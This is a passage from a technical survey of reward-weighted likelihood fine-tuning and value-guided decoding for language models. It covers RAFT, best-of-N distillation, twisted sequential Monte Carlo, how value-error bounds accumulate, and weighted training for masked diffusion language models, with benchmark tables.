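Both methods work for language models, and most of the mathematics stays the same. In practice, though, weighted training comes much closer to matching the performance of policy gradients than it did in Black and colleagues' image experiments. Value-weighted sampling also usually needs a trained value network, because models that generate text from left to right have no equivalent of the posterior-mean approximation.

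### From denoising steps to tokens

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write text from left to right, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The text so far, called the prefix, replaces the partly denoised state x_t, and drawing the next token replaces a denoising step. The tilted distribution and the soft value function keep their definitions. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding soft-optimal policy, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(v/α) and then normalises, where v is the soft value of the prefix with that token added.

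The likelihood of a text is exact, because it is the product of its token probabilities. Reward-weighted maximum likelihood therefore maximises

exp(r(y)/α) · Σ_h log p_θ(y_h | y_1, …, y_{h−1})

where y is the finished text and y_h its token number h. A single pass through the network gives all the terms of the sum, whereas a diffusion model needs a separate pass for every denoising step. Black and colleagues' objection that the training loss only bounds the likelihood does not apply here.

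Language models lack two other complications of diffusion models. Each sequence of tokens has only one left-to-right path, so the KL divergences of the individual steps add up to exactly the divergence between finished texts. Generation also does not start from random noise, so there is no bias from drawing that noise in the ordinary way.

Reward gradients are harder to use with language models. A small change in the token probabilities normally leaves the sampled token the same, so the derivative through sampling is zero. A relaxation can replace the sampled token with a weighted mixture of tokens, but a program that checks a mathematical answer cannot take a mixture as input. Policy gradients are therefore the main competing method. They need the log-probability of each sampled token, which takes little compute to obtain from an autoregressive model. For this reason, Tang, Dolga and colleagues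 (2025), in *wd1*, consider it unclear whether autoregressive models need weighted-likelihood training at all.

### Training on the best answers

Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) is the simplest weighted method for text. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and ordinary fine-tuning then trains the model on the highest-scoring ones. This is maximum likelihood with weights of 0 and 1. Reinforced self-training (ReST) also uses these weights. It generates a dataset, fine-tunes on the outputs above a reward threshold, and raises the threshold for the next round of fine-tuning.

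If RAFT keeps only the top answer to each prompt, as *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes it, the model learns to imitate best-of-N sampling. This is best-of-N distillation, and it removes the need to write N answers every time. When rewards never tie, the distilled model's target is

p_pre(y) · N · F(y)^(N−1)

where F(y) is the share of the reference model's answers that score lower than y. Best-of-N distillation is therefore also a form of weighted likelihood, but its weights depend on rank rather than on the size of the reward. With N = 4, an answer of median quality has a weight of 0.5, one at the 90th percentile has 2.9, and no answer can exceed 4. This avoids the enormous weights that exp(r/α) can produce. Repeating the procedure still compounds the tilt: three exact rounds with N = 4 give the same distribution as best-of-64.

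In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) compared RAFT with policy gradients on mathematics problems. They tuned each method separately. Each round used 1,024 problems with four answers each, and the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The table gives the average accuracy on three benchmarks, in per cent.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
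|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| Reinforce (plain policy gradient) | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |

RAFT almost matches PPO on the larger model and is 2.5 to 4 points behind GRPO. RAFT++ nearly matches GRPO, but it is a less pure example of weighted likelihood because it replaces the log-likelihood with the ratio of new to old token probabilities. It also limits that ratio, as PPO does, so it is close to PPO with a reward of 0 or 1.

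The reward has only two values, which helps explain the small gap. Any weight that depends on such a reward is a constant plus a multiple of the reward. The constant contributes nothing to the average gradient on fresh samples, so the first update of weighted training has the same average direction as a policy gradient at any temperature. With image rewards, which take many values, the two directions agree only at high temperatures.

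RAFT improved faster during the first 100 to 200 rounds, but its answers quickly became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. Negative examples did not always help. Xiong and colleagues found that training plain Reinforce on problems where all four answers were wrong did considerable harm. GRPO ignores such problems because it compares each answer with the group's average, and ignoring them accounted for most of its advantage over Reinforce. A version of Reinforce that dropped problems whose answers were all right or all wrong scored 56.4 and 28.5 per cent, slightly better than GRPO.

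### Choosing the next token by value

Value-guided decoding applies value-weighted sampling to tokens. A language model gives each possible next token a logit, which is its log-probability up to a constant. The sampler adds v/α to each logit and draws a token from the resulting distribution.

Suppose a model is writing a restaurant review that begins "The soup was", and the reward measures how positive the finished review is. The next token can be "cold", "fine" or "unlike". Every review that continues with "cold" gets a reward of 0, and every one that continues with "fine" gets 0.5. After "unlike", half the reviews continue with "anything I had tasted" and get 1, and half continue with "the picture on the menu" and get 0. At α = 0.25, the average of exp(r/α) after "unlike" is (54.6 + 1)/2 = 27.8, so its soft value is 0.25 × log 27.8 = 0.83.

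| Next token | Reference probability | Average reward | Soft value | Probability using average reward | Probability using soft value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| fine | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| unlike | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The average reward is the same for "fine" and "unlike", but the soft value is higher for "unlike" because later tokens can still lead to its good ending.

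The best-known methods use the average reward. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee et al., 2023) uses it to solve a different objective, which weighs each token's expected improvement against that token's KL divergence, and for that objective the solution is correct. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld et al., 2024) uses the same formula but presents it as the solution to the objective for whole texts, which strictly requires the soft value.

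Both methods train a value network. Uehara and colleagues explain in their 2025 tutorial that autoregressive models don't predict the finished text in one step, so the reward function has no prediction to score before generation ends. Masked language models, which fill in blanks in any order, do make such a prediction, and the posterior-mean approximation works for them as it does for diffusion models. For autoregressive models, Mudgal and colleagues train the value network either by Monte Carlo regression or with a Bellman equation whose target is the average value over all possible next tokens. The Bellman version can learn from other models' text.

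Language models also have large vocabularies, typically tens of thousands of tokens, so evaluating the prefix with each one added would take too long. Han and colleagues evaluate only the k tokens that the reference model considers most likely and give all the others the average of those k values. If processing one token takes m operations in the language model and n in the value network, their method takes about m + kn operations per token, while best-of-N takes N · (m + n).

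Han and colleagues tested the method on summaries, with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 preferred its summaries to PPO's 60 per cent of the time and to best-of-128's 49 per cent. The method matched best-of-128 with at most a sixth of the computation. When the reward was for conciseness, PPO reached a higher score but GPT-4 judged its summaries to be worse, a sign of over-optimisation. The method needs only the language model's output probabilities, so the team could also use it to teach GPT-3.5 to use tools without access to its weights.

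Mudgal and colleagues also proposed selecting whole blocks of text by value, as *CoDe* does for diffusion models. This method reached the same reward as best-of-N with up to ten times fewer candidates, and a user can start reading after the first block. They found that a value network trained for one language model could steer another. Such transfer is not guaranteed, because the value of a prefix depends on how the particular model would complete it.

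### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

In sequential Monte Carlo for text, each particle is a partial text. A function called a twist scores the particles and plays the role of exp(v/α). *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) shows that the best twist is the expected final weight of a prefix. With this twist, partial texts of every length are distributed like the beginnings of texts from the tilted distribution.

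A poor twist makes sampling less efficient but does not change the target distribution, so designers can write one by hand. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the example of a twist that favours partial sentences already containing words typical of the desired grammatical construction. A prefix that can no longer satisfy the requirement has zero weight, so the program can discard it at once.

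A twist can be learned contrastively. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) describes this as minimising the forward KL divergence between the true distribution of prefixes and the one the twist implies. Training raises the twist's value on prefixes from the target distribution and lowers it on prefixes that the current twist overweights. Samples from the target are not directly available, so training uses approximate samples from sequential Monte Carlo.

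### How value errors build up

Small errors in the value network can add up over a long text. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate this with a model that writes the letters a, b and c at random, and a reward that forbids c. The correct sampler writes a and b equally often. If the value network overrates every prefix ending in a by 10%, the sampler writes a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5.

This error hardly matters for one letter. For a whole text, we can measure it with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. This distance is about 0.19 for 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to ε√H for a text of H tokens, until it approaches its maximum of 1.

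A delay in the value estimates can be even worse than a bias. In the second example, the value network returns the correct value of the prefix without its last token. Every candidate for the next token then receives the same value, so the guidance has no effect, although the network's output reflects the quality of each choice one token later.

Their remedy, VGB, lets the sampler delete tokens. From each prefix, it either adds a token, weighted by the token's reference probability times the value of the new prefix, or deletes the last token, weighted by the current prefix's value. With these weights, the sampler in the long run moves equally often in each direction between any two neighbouring prefixes. It therefore visits finished texts in proportion to p_pre(y) · exp(r(y)/α), even if the intermediate values are wrong, as long as finished texts receive their true reward.

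If the values are within a constant factor of the truth, the analysed version of backtracking needs on the order of H³ steps to produce a finished text, and a refinement reduces this to H². When a small language model wrote test cases for Python functions, the error in the distribution of test-case lengths was 70 with VGB, compared with 92 with ordinary token-by-token guidance. Two other measures barely differed.

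Zhu and Lu analyse a different kind of error, the Bellman error, which is the mismatch between the value of a prefix and the average value after one more step. They assume that the two always agree within a factor of 1 + ε. The distribution of a single guided text of T steps is then within a total variation distance of 2Tε from the target. With 500 steps, this bound is informative only if ε is below 0.001.

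They also prove that, in the worst case, any sampler's computation grows at least as fast as (1 + ε)^(2T/3). With ε = 0.1, this factor is about 575 for 100 steps and 4 × 10²⁷ for 1,000. If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/T, the factor stays bounded, and sequential Monte Carlo needs only polynomial time. VGB's guarantee is consistent with this result because it assumes that every value is close to the truth. Small Bellman errors don't ensure this, since they can multiply over many steps into a huge total error.

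The same analysis covers soft value-based decoding for diffusion models, which Zhu and Lu treat as the same procedure, so errors can accumulate in both kinds of model. The danger is greater for text because answers can be long, but a language model can make fewer decisions by choosing blocks of tokens. With 50-token blocks, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 decisions instead of 1,000.

### Does a more accurate value give better answers?

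Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that the error of sequential Monte Carlo with N particles is at most

H · √( C · (D + 1) / N )

where C limits how much one token can raise the true expected weight, and D measures the error in the value model as a χ² divergence. The bound describes how the error scales, but it is too loose for choosing N. For 64 tokens, C = 2 and perfect values, it would take about 820,000 particles to guarantee an error of 0.1.

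Even with perfect values, ordinary sequential Monte Carlo needs a number of particles that grows at least like √H, because at each step it can choose only among the few tokens it has drawn from the reference model. Golowich and colleagues show that with rejection sampling at each step, perfect values allow exact sampling with a single particle.

They first tested the theory on a task with a known target, where the model had to write as if it had received a different prompt. As predicted, more accurate values gave smaller sampling errors. They then tried the method on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A separate model scored partial solutions, and the program kept the highest-scoring of 32 final answers. Over 100 runs per problem, sequential Monte Carlo did at least as well as best-of-32 on the vast majority of problems.

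On these problems, however, a less accurate value model often gave more correct answers. Golowich and colleagues suspect that exaggerating the differences between values removes wrong partial solutions more effectively, although it also removes some correct ones. Finding one correct answer does not require reproducing the whole target distribution, and the same distinction applies to soft value-based decoding at α = 0.

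### Masked diffusion language models

Weighted likelihood has a clearer advantage in masked diffusion language models, such as LLaDA, which start from a fully masked answer and reveal its tokens in any order. The probability of an answer is an average over all possible orders, and there are too many orders to compute it exactly, so it has to be estimated. GRPO uses the ratio of an answer's probabilities under the new and old models, and a small error in the estimated log-probabilities becomes a large error in the ratio. If the difference between the two log-probabilities is wrong by 0.5, for example, the ratio is wrong by a factor of 1.65. Weighted likelihood uses only the current model's log-probability and doesn't exponentiate it.

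Tang and colleagues' method, wd1, gives each answer a positive weight that rises exponentially with its reward and subtracts a second weight that falls exponentially with it. Each set of weights sums to one. Suppose four answers have rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the temperature is 1. The positive weights are 0.475 for the correct answer and 0.175 for each wrong one, and the negative weights are 0.109 and 0.297. The net weights are 0.366 and −0.122, so training makes the correct answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four answers have the same reward, the weights cancel and the model doesn't change.

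Distribution matching policy optimisation (DMPO), from Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, aims at the tilted distribution itself. Its weights are proportional to

exp(r(y)/α) · p_pre(y | order) / p_old(y | order)

where p_old is the model that generated the answer, and both probabilities use the order in which it revealed the tokens. For a fixed order, these probabilities are exact. The ratio keeps the target fixed as the model changes, as in Denker and colleagues' method for image models. In practice, wd1 omits the reference model, so repeated rounds can compound its tilt. DMPO then masks the finished answers again at random and trains with the ordinary pre-training loss, multiplied by these weights.

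The table shows percentage accuracy for answers of up to 256 tokens. In Countdown, the solver must combine given numbers to reach a target number. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The method d1 combines supervised fine-tuning with a version of GRPO.

| Method | Source of the figures | Sudoku | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA before training | Tang and colleagues | 6.7 | 19.5 | 76.7 | 32.4 |
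| d1 | Tang and colleagues | 17.6 | 25.8 | 78.2 | 34.4 |
| wd1, positive weights only | Tang and colleagues | 6.7 | 13.7 | 65.7 | 29.4 |
| wd1 | Tang and colleagues | 76.4 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 34.4 |
| LLaDA before training | Zhu and colleagues | 6.1 | 14.5 | 79.8 | 35.0 |
| d1 | Zhu and colleagues | 11.0 | 26.6 | 81.4 | 36.6 |
| DMPO | Zhu and colleagues | 63.8 | 80.9 | 82.4 | 38.2 |

Both weighted methods do far better than d1 on the puzzles, but their advantage on mathematics is small or absent. The Sudoku results also depend heavily on the training run. The accuracy of wd1 was 25.2 per cent after 5,000 steps and 76.4 per cent after 12,500. Zhu and colleagues compared DMPO with a wd1 score of only 22.0 per cent, so DMPO's large lead on Sudoku does not hold against the longer run. DMPO reached only 25.7 per cent when training started from a supervised fine-tuned version of LLaDA.

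Training with only positive weights did not improve the model on any of the four tasks. Without a correction, DMPO also failed to improve the model on Sudoku when batches were small. Zhu and colleagues explain that a small batch can miss the best answers, and positive weights then reinforce whatever answers it contains. Subtracting a baseline from the weights solved the problem.

These failures are compatible with RAFT's success because the weights differ. In the example with four answers, the three wrong ones together receive 52 per cent of the positive weight, whereas RAFT would give them none. The experiments therefore show only that mild exponential weights need a baseline in small groups. Tang and colleagues did not test a filter or a much lower temperature, so their results do not show that every method needs negative weights.

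The weighted methods also needed less computation for training. A training step took 81 seconds with wd1 and 104 with d1, because wd1 needs fewer likelihood estimates. DMPO reached d1's reward on Countdown with 31 per cent of the computation. Part of this reduction came from a faster sampler, which DMPO can use because it trains on finished answers. DMPO also remained stable with 24 updates on the same batch of answers.
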